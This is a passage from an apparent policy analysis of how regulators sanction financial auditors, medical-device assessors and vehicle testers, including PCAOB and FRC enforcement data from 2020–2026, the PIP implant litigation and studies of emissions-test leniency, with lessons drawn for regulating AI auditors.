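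Other research on the same industry gives more support to measures short of a fine. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Those actions may have included penalties as well as notices, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

### Press releases about workplace safety

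Publicity can deter violations even when the fine stays the same. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever a penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. Employers on either side had received similar fines, so they differed mainly in whether OSHA sent out a press release.

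Johnson then examined later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same industry. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect was weaker further away but extended up to 50 kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

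The size of the effect is uncertain. One estimate in the appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* is that violations fell by 0.43 per inspection, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.92 to a rise of 0.06. It compares all cases above and below the cutoff, whether or not OSHA issued a press release, so it probably understates the effect of publicity.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that employers improved safety after bad publicity only where unions were strong. The publicity probably gave workers more power to demand safer conditions, and unions helped them use it. Customers can also react. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised safety violations there.

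Every employer near the cutoff had received a fine of about $40,000 or more, so Johnson measured what publicity added to a substantial fine, not whether a public reprimand would work without one. However, the former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

### Private remediation in the United States

The PCAOB threatens to publish criticisms of an audit firm but lets the firm avoid publication. Its inspection reports have two parts. One describes deficient audits and is public from the start. The other contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises staff, which US law forbids the PCAOB to publish for at least 12 months (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process*, 2024).

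During that year the firm corrects the faults and sends the PCAOB evidence that it has done so. Staff can comment on a draft, and they recommend whether the PCAOB's board should accept each correction. If the board is not satisfied, it publishes the criticism and adds the firm to a public list, according to the PCAOB's *Remediation* page.

This arrangement gives the firm a strong reason to act after it receives the criticism. Suppose publication would cost a firm $1 million in lost business and correcting the fault would cost $0.3 million. The firm gains by correcting it if that raises its chance of avoiding publication by more than 30 percentage points. Immediate publication would do the damage at once, so the firm would have less to gain from improving.

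The same arrangement gives firms less reason to prevent faults, because a firm that expects a year to fix any problem privately can wait for inspectors to find it. The process can also take much longer than a year. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008, the first time it had published such criticisms of a Big Four firm.

Publication probably hurts small firms most, since they are the ones that seem to lose clients and face more lawsuits after critical inspection reports. That evidence concerns deficient audits, though, and publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control could have different effects.

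While the criticisms are private, clients and investors may rely on an auditor that the regulator knows has serious weaknesses. This would be a particular problem for AI audits, because a developer could release and replace a model within the year. A regulator could keep its general criticisms private but require the auditor to recheck any safety claim that the weaknesses might have affected.

### The British approach

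The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervises and disciplines auditors in the United Kingdom, uses private correction as well as settlements and public sanctions. According to the FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), its staff finished assessing 41 possible cases in the year to March 2026. They closed 28 with no further action, sent seven for formal investigation and chose to handle six through Constructive Engagement, a private process for correcting faults.

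In Constructive Engagement, the audit firm analyses what caused the problem and agrees improvements with its FRC supervisor, who checks whether staff follow them. In one case, inspectors found weak testing of expected loan losses in a firm's 2021 audit. The firm blamed inexperienced staff and inadequate guidance. It wrote new guidance and set up a group of specialists, and the supervisor reviewed samples of its work from the next three years' audits.

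The FRC concluded 11 of these cases during the year, an average of 17 months after opening them. It kept some open until later audits showed enough improvement. Those audits are better evidence than a firm's promise to improve, but the FRC has not compared these firms with similar ones that it left alone.

Formal investigations led to sanctions in 11 cases, ten of which ended by agreement. Discounts reduced the FRC's fines by 29%, from £18.2 million to £12.9 million. In settled audit cases, the discounts ranged from 25% to 43%.

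An auditor can get one discount on a fine for exceptional cooperation and another for admitting faults and settling early. KPMG and one of its partners received both after failures in the audit of the retailer N Brown. The FRC took off 12.5% because KPMG had carried out two reviews of its own work and admitted several breaches, then took 35% off the remainder for settling early. Together, the discounts reduced the fine from £1.34 million to £762,125 (£1.34 million × 0.875 × 0.65).

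The settled cases still took 50 months on average, although two unusually complex ones raised the figure. The only case that went to a tribunal took 28 months, but it concerned a finance director who had ignored the FRC's requests, which is much easier to prove than a bad audit. The investigation takes up most of the time in a typical case, and a settlement at the end cannot shorten it.

The FRC also has not used the time it saved to open more cases. It opened seven investigations during the year, compared with an average of 11 over the previous eight years, and its enforcement team shrank from 64 people to 61. Serious failures may have become rarer, but on these figures the discounts did not raise the probability of investigation.

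### Sanctions other than fines

Every audit firm and partner whom the FRC sanctioned that year received a severe reprimand, so clients could learn little from the reprimand about how serious a case was. The FRC's other non-financial sanctions vary more between cases, because it designs them to correct specific faults.

At the accounting firm BDO, a senior manager put partners' signatures on 39 audit reports without permission between 2012 and 2019. Two partners admitted that they had done little or no work on audits they were responsible for. The FRC fined BDO £5.85 million after a discount and barred one partner from audit work for three years and the other for six. It also ordered BDO to report every six months for two years on whether its new controls were working.

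King & King, a firm with six partners, had become too dependent on companies linked to the GFG Alliance, a steel and energy business. They provided 41% of the firm's revenue in the 2021 financial year. The firm had judged each audit fee separately and concluded that none was large enough to threaten its independence. The FRC barred it for five years from seeking registration to audit listed companies and other public-interest clients, and for two years from accepting new audits of certain large private companies.

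The fine alone might not have deterred King & King. The firm and the partner in charge of the audits paid a combined £378,684 after a discount, while the partner had earned £877,467 before tax from GFG work over two years. The comparison is imperfect because the case covered only four of the 144 GFG companies that the firm audited. The FRC's *AEP Sanctions Policy* (2026) says that sanctions should remove any financial gain from a breach. A regulator of AI auditors would need the same rule if auditors could earn more from a client they depended on than they would lose in a fine.

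### The July 2026 reforms

On 1 July 2026 the FRC introduced two faster ways to resolve audit cases, the Accelerated Procedure and the Early Admissions Process. According to RPC's *The new 2026 FRC audit enforcement procedure*, the Accelerated Procedure lets the FRC's head of enforcement start settlement talks as soon as there is enough information and, if the talks fail, decide whether the auditor is liable. Auditors who use either route can get up to 25% off a fine for cooperating, up from 15%. Combined with a 35% discount for settling early, the full 25% would cut a fine by 51%.

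The FRC also created Published Constructive Engagement. Under the older process, other audit firms could learn only from anonymous examples. The FRC's *Our Approach to Audit Enforcement* (2026) commits it to publishing outcomes under the new process. Publication could deter other auditors at little extra cost, but it may also make firms less candid about their mistakes. The reforms are too recent for anyone to know which effect is larger.

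### The case for leniency

Lenient treatment can correct faults sooner. The FRC's private cases took about a third as long as its settled cases, although they were also less serious. A firm is more likely to hand over evidence and explain what went wrong if it expects help than if it expects a large fine, which gives it reason to answer every question through its lawyers. During one FRC investigation, an audit firm deleted a potentially large number of its team's emails.

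Leniency can also persuade auditors to report faults that a regulator would never find. Shimshack and Ward cite a 1994 paper in which Kaplow and Shavell showed that such leniency need not weaken deterrence. For example, an auditor who stays silent might face a 10% chance of a $2 million fine, an expected cost of $200,000. If the fine for those who confess were $190,000, the auditor would do better to confess, and careless work would still cost almost as much as before.

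The discount in this example is more than 90%, far larger than any the FRC offers. An auditor who stays silent and gets caught can still settle early for 35% off, so confessing first adds only the discount for cooperation. If that discount is 12.5%, confessing saves money only when the chance of being caught is above 87.5%, and at the new maximum of 25%, only when it is above 75%. These discounts therefore give auditors little reason to reveal a hidden problem, though they do reward cooperation after the regulator has found one.

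Audit firms have more reason to report their own breaches if doing so leads to private correction with no fine. Only one of the FRC investigations that ended in sanctions that year began with a firm reporting its own breaches. Firms may have reported other faults that the FRC handled privately, but its review does not give a figure.

### Publicity, named individuals and a credible next step

A private warning deters only if ignoring it leads to something worse. The FRC considers repeated faults when it decides whether to open an investigation. However, all 11 private cases it concluded in the year to March 2026 involved problems that inspectors had found, while none of the audit investigations it opened under its main procedure that year or the year before came from an inspection. Auditors could conclude that the worst likely result of a bad inspection is a private programme of improvements.

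A regulator can look for signs that persuasion is failing before the next bad audit. Dharmasiri and colleagues cite research on the letters that audit firms write in response to PCAOB inspections. Firms that wrote in a more negative tone were more likely to have later inspection findings that contributed to a restatement. A negative letter could be a reason to inspect a firm again sooner, though it does not prove that the firm will ignore its faults, and punishing firms for disagreeing would discourage honest objections.

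Naming individuals can make a light sanction more serious, because colleagues and employers know whom to hold responsible, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Swedish sanctions named individual auditors, and those at Big Four firms lost pay even though they kept their clients. The PCAOB was less likely to fine a firm if the same order also sanctioned an individual, which could let a firm blame one person for a fault in its own procedures. At BDO, partners had no reliable way to see which audits they were responsible for, so punishing only the two partners would not have fixed the problem.

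Publicising a sanction works only if someone who hears about it can punish the offender. Unions did this to employers after OSHA's press releases, but clients and investors stopped reacting to PCAOB censures of the largest American audit firms. AI developers may react even less, since a developer that wants a favourable report has little reason to avoid an auditor reprimanded for leniency. A public reprimand would then deter AI auditors only if governments, insurers or the developers' customers refused to rely on reprimanded auditors' reports.

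## The rise and fall of American audit enforcement, 2022 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2024 the PCAOB more than doubled the number of disciplinary cases it completed each year and raised its penalties roughly thirtyfold. Enforcement then fell, and in early 2026 new cases almost stopped. Throughout these years the PCAOB published the share of inspected audits it found deficient.

| Year | Cases completed | Penalties in auditing cases | Deficient audits, all firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
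|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | $1.5 million | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 21 | $1.1 million | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 42 | $10.5 million | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46 | $19.7 million | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 51 | $35.5 million | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 37 | $17.6 million | – | 8% |

The enforcement figures come from *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, an annual count by the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research. Its count of "auditing cases" excludes breaches such as late filing and refusal to cooperate with inspectors. The deficiency rates up to 2024 come from Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the 2025 rate comes from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The inspection reports behind the 2025 figure cover only the six largest firms, so the table has no rate for all firms that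 year.

### The rise under Erica Williams

The SEC oversees the PCAOB and can dismiss its board members at will. In 2021 Gary Gensler, the SEC's new chair, replaced almost the whole board. Two senators had accused the old board of weakening independence rules and cutting back inspections and enforcement (Forman, 2024, *2023 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*). Erica Williams became the PCAOB's chair in January 2022.

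Under Williams, the PCAOB completed 134 auditing cases and imposed $83.0 million in penalties, 76% of the total it had ever imposed in such cases. It fined 97% of the firms and individuals it disciplined in these cases, compared with 61% over its whole history, and the median fine on a firm was $75,000, compared with $20,000. Severity therefore rose much more than the number of cases.

In April 2024, the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, the largest fine in the PCAOB's history. Hundreds of the firm's staff had shared answers to training tests over about five years, and the firm had misled PCAOB investigators about what it knew. The fine made up 70% of the year's auditing penalties. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about $10.5 million, the same as in 2022 and little more than half the 2023 figure.

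### The fall in 2025

Paul Atkins became chair of the SEC in April 2025 and dismissed Williams from the PCAOB, which she left on 22 July. The PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases that year before she left and five afterwards. It imposed over 98% of the year's auditing penalties before her departure.

These figures exaggerate the effect of Williams's departure, because the PCAOB had also completed most of its 2024 cases early in the year. Brattle's *Heightened PCAOB and SEC Enforcement Against Auditors Continues in H1 2024* (2024) reports that the PCAOB had imposed $35 million in penalties by the end of June 2024. It imposed only about $1 million or less in the rest of the year. It completed ten auditing cases in the second half of 2024, when Williams was in charge, and nine in the second half of 2025.

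The fall in total penalties from 2024 to 2025 also depends on the Dutch case. Without that fine, penalties rose from about $10.5 million to $17.6 million, and the median fine on a firm rose from $60,000 to $175,000. Enforcement fell most clearly in the first quarter of 2026. The PCAOB had completed 18 auditing cases in the first quarter of each of the two previous years. It issued two orders on 13 January 2026 but announced no cases between the new chair's arrival on 10 February and the end of March.

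The SEC cut back more sharply. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the agency brought only two cases against auditors in 2025, and that its penalties fell from $16.5 million to $230,000. A wider count that includes companies and executives accused of accounting violations fell from 31 cases to ten. Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply* (2026) reports that nearly all the money in those ten cases came from Gensler's last three weeks in office.

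Some of this decline was probably temporary. Both regulators had interim leaders for part of 2025, a 43-day government shutdown delayed their work, and Congress considered abolishing the PCAOB. But the PCAOB cut its 2026 enforcement budget by 15%, more than the 9.4% cut to its overall budget.

### New leaders and policies in 2026

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years at the firm, according to the PCAOB (2026). When the SEC (2026) announced the new board, Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors".

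In July the PCAOB changed two policies on settlements. Its staff now generally recommend leaving the audited company's name out of an order unless the company's problems are already public or another authority is taking public action. They also no longer routinely require auditors who settle to promise not to deny the findings. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that the orders of 21 and 23 July left out the companies' names, while the January orders had included them. Both changes probably make the threat of reputational damage a weaker deterrent. Investors may not learn that a disciplinary order concerns the audit of a company whose shares they own, and an auditor can settle a case and then tell clients that the PCAOB was wrong.

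The PCAOB also proposed in June to loosen a new quality-control standard that is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. Under the proposal, a firm that finds a fault in one audit would have to check its other audits for it only if the fault was serious enough to undermine an audit's evidence or conclusion. The PCAOB's draft strategic plan would focus enforcement on conduct that harms investors. In August the board announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

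Other decisions point towards continued enforcement. The PCAOB appointed a new enforcement director in June and reorganised the division into five specialist units in November. One, a "superintelligence unit", will assess emerging risks from the use of such technology in company audits (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). On 30 September a federal court ruled for the PCAOB in a case two anonymous auditors brought over its disciplinary proceedings, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026).

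In November the PCAOB also revoked the registration of 97 firms, the largest mass revocation in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). The number alone is weak evidence of tougher discipline, because a firm can lose its registration over unpaid fees or missing reports as well as bad audits.

The SEC may take over part of the PCAOB's work. In August it created a unit to handle accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors. King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026), written when the SEC was still recruiting for the unit, predicted that the unit would concentrate on the worst offenders. SEC hearings are public, unlike the PCAOB's, and auditors have one fewer chance to appeal than in PCAOB cases. Auditors could therefore face fewer sanctions, but those sanctions could come sooner and attract more attention.

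So far the SEC's overall activity has continued to fall. It brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Brattle's analysts expect the PCAOB's annual cases to return to the levels of 2018 to 2021, when they averaged 23. They think penalties could fall by 85%, to less than $3 million a year.

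### Why the table does not show cause and effect

Enforcement and deficiency rates both rose until 2023, then deficiency rates fell while enforcement kept increasing. This pattern could mean that sanctions made audits worse, or that they made audits better after a delay. The timing of the 2022 increase in enforcement helps researchers because it followed a change of political control and was not simply a reaction to one bad year of audits. But the new policy applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

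Fines also take a long time to affect published inspection results. The first full round of annual audits after the Dutch fine in April 2024 covered companies' 2024 accounts, and auditors signed most of those audits in early 2025. The PCAOB inspected a sample during 2025 and published the largest firms' results in August 2026, 28 months after the fine. Auditors had finished most of that work before Williams left, so the later fall in enforcement cannot have affected how well they did it.

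Firms and individuals outside the United States paid over 90% of the auditing penalties in 2025, but the sharp fall in deficiencies occurred at the Big Four's American firms. The fines could explain that fall only if sanctioning a foreign firm also deterred poor auditing at its American counterpart, and Guo found no such effect between national firms in the same network after exam-cheating cases.

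Smaller firms provide another reason for doubt. In 2023, 33 of the PCAOB's 46 new cases involved firms outside the large international networks. Eight American firms of this kind have enough clients to need an inspection every year. According to the PCAOB, their combined deficiency rate fell only from 53% to 52% in 2024, while the Big Four's fell from 26% to 20%. Many of the 33 cases involved firms other than these eight, however, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

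The inspected audits are also an unreliable sample, because the PCAOB chooses most of them by risk. Suppose that 30% of risky audits and 10% of ordinary ones are deficient. If risky audits make up 80% of the sample, inspectors will find deficiencies in 26% of the audits they inspect. If the share of risky audits drops to 40%, the rate falls to 18% even if no auditor does better work.

Audit firms also had their own reasons to improve. EY attributed its 2025 result, its best ever, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The pandemic had disrupted audits earlier in the period, so some recovery was likely anyway. In 2020, the Big Four's deficiency rate was only 12% and the PCAOB imposed $1.5 million in penalties, so low deficiency rates are possible without high fines.

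Finally, the regulator may have changed what it counts as a deficiency. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, raises this possibility in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). On their earlier trend, the Big Four's 2025 deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17%, depending on the starting year, rather than 8%. Kramer estimates a probability of about 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the improvement from 2024. His calculation does not show whether the cause was better audits, easier inspections or a less risky sample.

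Kramer also notes that all four reports carried the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. EY's came last, and its deficiency rate had fallen furthest, from 28% to 5%. One possible explanation, which Kramer acknowledges is speculative, is that firms persuaded the board to remove some of its inspectors' findings. Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they took no part in any challenge by the firm.

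Some of the improvement was visible before the new board arrived. In September 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, said preliminary results for the six largest firms were better than in 2024. He gave no figure, so the improvement may have been modest at that point and become large later.

### Did the fines work or punish minor faults?

Supporters of heavy enforcement can point to two years of falling deficiency rates after penalties reached record levels. The improvement extended beyond the Big Four. At BDO's American firm, inspectors found deficiencies in 86% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said in March 2025 that the board had challenged the profession to do better. But the eight initiatives the PCAOB listed to explain the progress, such as guidance, support for smaller firms and meetings with companies' audit committees, did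 not include fines.

Critics argue that the PCAOB increased its totals by pursuing minor faults. More than a third of its cases from 2022 to 2024 came from "sweeps", in which it investigated many firms at once for the same breach. Some sweeps concerned Form AP, on which a firm names the partner responsible for each audit. Christina Ho, a former board member, argues that such cases diverted resources from serious violations. King & Spalding also criticises the PCAOB for bringing many cases unrelated to deficient audits, although the law firm advises auditors the PCAOB investigates.

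The PCAOB's orders partly support this criticism. Of its 33 auditing cases in 2025, only one mentioned a restatement and only one mentioned a material weakness in a company's controls. But a fault can be serious before it causes an error in the accounts. The Dutch firm cheated on tests rather than audits, but it also lied to the regulator's investigators, and a regulator cannot supervise a firm that does that.

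Both sides could be partly right, since a regulator can deter bad audits and still waste effort on paperwork. Counting cases cannot settle the argument, because a late form and a fabricated audit each count as one case.

### BF Borgers and the cost of closing an auditor

In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from practising before it as accountants. The bar had much the same effect as revocation, because the firm could no longer audit listed companies. According to King & Spalding's summary of the SEC's order, the firm had deliberately and systematically failed to audit properly and had falsified its working papers. It had also skipped a required quality review for at least 1,625 public filings, while certifying that it had followed PCAOB standards.

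The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. These payments made up about 85% of the SEC's penalties against auditors in 2024. Much of the drop in those penalties the following year therefore occurred because there was no similar case.

The SEC found that 369 clients had used the firm's audits or reviews in their public filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Those that were still clients in May 2024 had to find a new auditor before filing their next accounts. The new auditor also had to re-audit any earlier years that the company included in a new annual report.

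The total cost to clients is uncertain, but it could easily have exceeded the penalties. If 300 companies each spent an extra $150,000, for example, the total would be $45 million. Part of that would be the price of proper audits, which BF Borgers had charged for but never done. Companies that filed late because they could not find an auditor quickly would have lost more.

Leaving the firm in business would have been hard to justify, because its owner was responsible for the fraud and private remediation depends on a firm's honesty. A regulator that bars an AI auditor would face a similar problem with the safety claims the auditor had already approved, and far fewer replacement auditors would be available to recheck them.

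### What the data of 2027 and 2028 could show

Audits of companies' 2025 accounts are the first that firms did mostly after Williams left. The PCAOB inspects them during 2026 and should publish most of the results in 2027. Results for the 2026 accounts should follow in 2028.

A rise in deficiency rates would be strong evidence that audits had become worse, because a more lenient regulator should find fewer faults in the same work. Low rates would be harder to interpret, since they could come from good audits or undemanding inspections. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that Logothetis also plans to change how inspections work. This could make the new figures incomparable with the old ones. The PCAOB could avoid this by having inspectors review a random sample of audits using the 2024 methods.

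Restatements do not depend on how strict inspectors are, but researchers would need about 8,150 audits from before the change and another 8,150 from after it to reliably detect a rise in serious errors from 5% to 6%. Each group would be almost as large as the total number of public companies that pay fees to the PCAOB, which is 8,400. Many errors in the 2026 accounts will not be discovered until after 2028, and some may never be discovered if the SEC investigates fewer companies.

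Comparisons between groups would be more informative than a national average. Researchers could divide American audit firms by how often the PCAOB had sanctioned firms of their size before 2025, since firms that faced more enforcement had more reason to relax when it fell. If restatements rose mainly among clients of the more heavily sanctioned group, and the two groups had followed similar trends before 2025, the threat of sanctions had probably been improving that group's work. Researchers could also compare American firms with British ones, although the FRC's reforms of July 2026 also changed enforcement in Britain.

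## Discipline of product-safety assessors, vehicle testers and doctors

AI auditors often have to judge whether a product could injure people, whereas financial auditors check figures. Medical-device assessors, vehicle testers and doctors make similar judgements, and governments have long been able to take away their right to practise. Inspectors can also retest an implant or a car, so some of this evidence measures the quality of the work more directly than financial restatements do.

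### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a notified body must assess a higher-risk medical device before the manufacturer can sell it. Notified bodies are organisations that a national authority has designated for this work. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland certified them, but for years PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

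The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* explains why the fraud lasted until 2010. Nobody tested the implants in a laboratory, and notified bodies always announced their visits. An unusually high rate of ruptures led to an investigation. Surprise visits might have helped. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones may be better for finding organisational problems.

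AI auditors may get no such early warning. The implants failed separately, so doctors could notice too many ruptures while most implants were still intact. If a model's safeguards against biological weapons are faulty, the first visible sign could be an attack.

### Opposite rulings on the same inspections

Six distributors and 1,700 women sued TÜV Rheinland in France over breast implants. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay each woman about $3,300. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to return the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV Rheinland had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

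In February 2021 judges in Aix-en-Provence ruled the other way and awarded more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, or at least €39 million in total. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges thought TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had not bought enough approved gel for the number of implants it made. Three months later the Paris Court of Appeal cleared the firm of liability for implants from before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The conflict went to France's Supreme Court, which issued four more decisions in May 2023.

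German courts consistently sided with TÜV Rheinland. According to the firm's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023), they dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. A German court referred one case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but must act if it has evidence that a device may break the rules. The EU court left the conditions for liability to national law, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) suggested might increase uncertainty.

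These judgments concern the same firm's inspections of the same manufacturer, so they differed largely because of the courts and the law they applied. An assessor could not have known in 2005 whether checking purchase records was part of its duty. The size of the penalty was also uncertain, and the 2021 award came 11 years after the fraud ended. As the economic models predict, a standard this vague could lead assessors to do too much or too little.

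The French judges' reasoning suggests a simple check for AI auditors. Just as TÜV Rheinland could have compared gel purchases with production, an AI auditor could compare a developer's computing records with the number of safety tests it reports. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that a court may hold them liable for a client's fraud if a thorough inspection would have exposed it. Yet in the criminal case against PIP's executives, the French courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

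### Joint inspections and a shortage of assessors

After the scandal, European governments began inspecting notified bodies in joint teams of officials from several countries and the Commission. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reports that the teams had inspected 12 bodies by October 2013 and that at least five had received sanctions. Three lost their designation under the main medical-device law, and one lost its designation for active implants such as pacemakers. The joint inspections were voluntary at first, but an EU regulation made them compulsory in 2013.

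At least five sanctions from 12 inspections is a high rate, which suggests that national authorities had tolerated faults that a mixed team would not. But if the teams visited the bodies that worried them most, the rate among all notified bodies would have been lower.

The number of bodies that could assess general medical devices fell from 73 to 63 in a year, according to Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). Clinica attributes the decline to tighter regulation and the need for greater expertise. The 14% fall includes bodies that merged or chose to stop offering the service, as well as any that authorities removed.

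The shortage became worse when the EU replaced its medical-device laws and required every notified body to qualify again. *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020) lists 47 active applications under the new Medical Devices Regulation in December 2020, but only 18 designations. The regulation took effect five months later. In a 2025 reform proposal, the European Commission acknowledged that the very low number of notified bodies had created bottlenecks in certification. By the end of February 2024 there were 45 designated bodies for medical devices and diagnostic tests, according to a Commission survey.

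The new system also makes checks more regular. MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) describes a complete reassessment three years after designation and every four years after that. But counts of inspections and designations do not measure whether the remaining assessors catch more dangerous devices. Measuring that would require a second team to reassess a sample of devices from before and after the reforms.

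AI auditing could face a similar bottleneck because it has few specialists. A regulator could ease the bottleneck by approving auditors before an audit becomes compulsory. It could also restrict an auditor's licence instead of revoking it, as European authorities did when they withdrew a designation for one type of device. An auditor that had mishandled a biosecurity test might still be able to check defences against hackers.

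### Vehicle testers who compete for customers

Many governments let private garages decide whether a car is clean and safe enough to drive. The owner pays for the test but gains little from a strict one, since most of the pollution harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied how competition affects these garages, using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

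The state fixed the price of a test at $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. A loyal customer could be worth far more than the test fee, since servicing and repairing one popular car cost about $2,200 a year.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is about one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they had few regular customers and most closed within two years.

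Two comparisons make it unlikely that cars in busy areas were simply in better condition. Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and found that nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. They also compared cars from 1996 to 2000, which could pass with two of their computer's self-checks incomplete, with newer cars, which were allowed only one. The stricter limit made it harder to pass a faulty car by erasing its fault codes. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

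In 2010, New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition had its effect while the regulator was imposing these sanctions, but the study did not test what the sanctions achieved.

Selling other services to the same customer also seems to weaken testing. Raji and colleagues cite research in which garages with more to sell passed more cars that did not meet the standards. In California, an early audit of 191 stations found incomplete inspections 61% of the time at stations that also did repairs and 48% of the time at test-only stations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). An AI auditor that also sells consulting to developers would have a similar conflict of interest.

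### Weekly inspections that did not stop false passes

Chile removed this conflict by banning its vehicle-testing stations from doing repairs. Government inspectors visit each station about once a week without warning, and the government rotates them so they do not become friendly with the staff. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found that stations still became much more lenient when they gained a competitor.

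One study compared 13 local markets where the government had allowed a new inspection station to open with 49 where it had not. It tracked individual cars over time to compare results for the same car at the same station. The new competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

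Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the markets with a new competitor. Growth in the number of vehicles could explain part of that increase, because the government mainly added inspection stations where that number was rising. That growth does not explain why the same cars became more likely to pass.

Barahona and colleagues suggest that frequent visits achieved so little because inspectors could check whether machines worked and premises were clean, but could not easily see a falsified test. Their second reason is that when every station in a town is lenient, none has a suspicious pass rate. In the deterrence condition, p therefore stayed low however often inspectors came. Over ten years the government ended only three concessions (contracts to run stations) for issuing certificates without inspecting vehicles.

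Their model also shows how leniency can become hard to reverse. Suppose two stations earn $30 per test, and a station that cheats while its rival is honest attracts two-thirds of the drivers. Let c be the expected penalty for each car that a cheating station tests. Per driver in the town, a station's earnings are:

| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $30 × 1/2 = $15 | $30 × 1/3 = $10 |
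| Station cheats | ($30 − c) × 2/3 | ($30 − c) × 1/2 |

Cheating is profitable for a station if the penalty c is below $7.50 when its rival is honest, or below $10 when its rival cheats. A penalty of $9 would therefore keep two honest stations honest, but would not stop two stations that already cheat. A regulator of AI auditors may likewise find it easier to enforce high standards from the start than to restore them after leniency has become normal.

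Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single testing station, or assigning drivers to stations as the Gujarat trial assigned auditors to factories. A station with a monopoly does not have to fear losing customers, but revoking its licence would be harder because drivers would have nowhere else to go until a replacement opened. Assignment looks more practical for AI audits because there are only a handful of qualified auditors.

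### Licence suspensions and repeat tests

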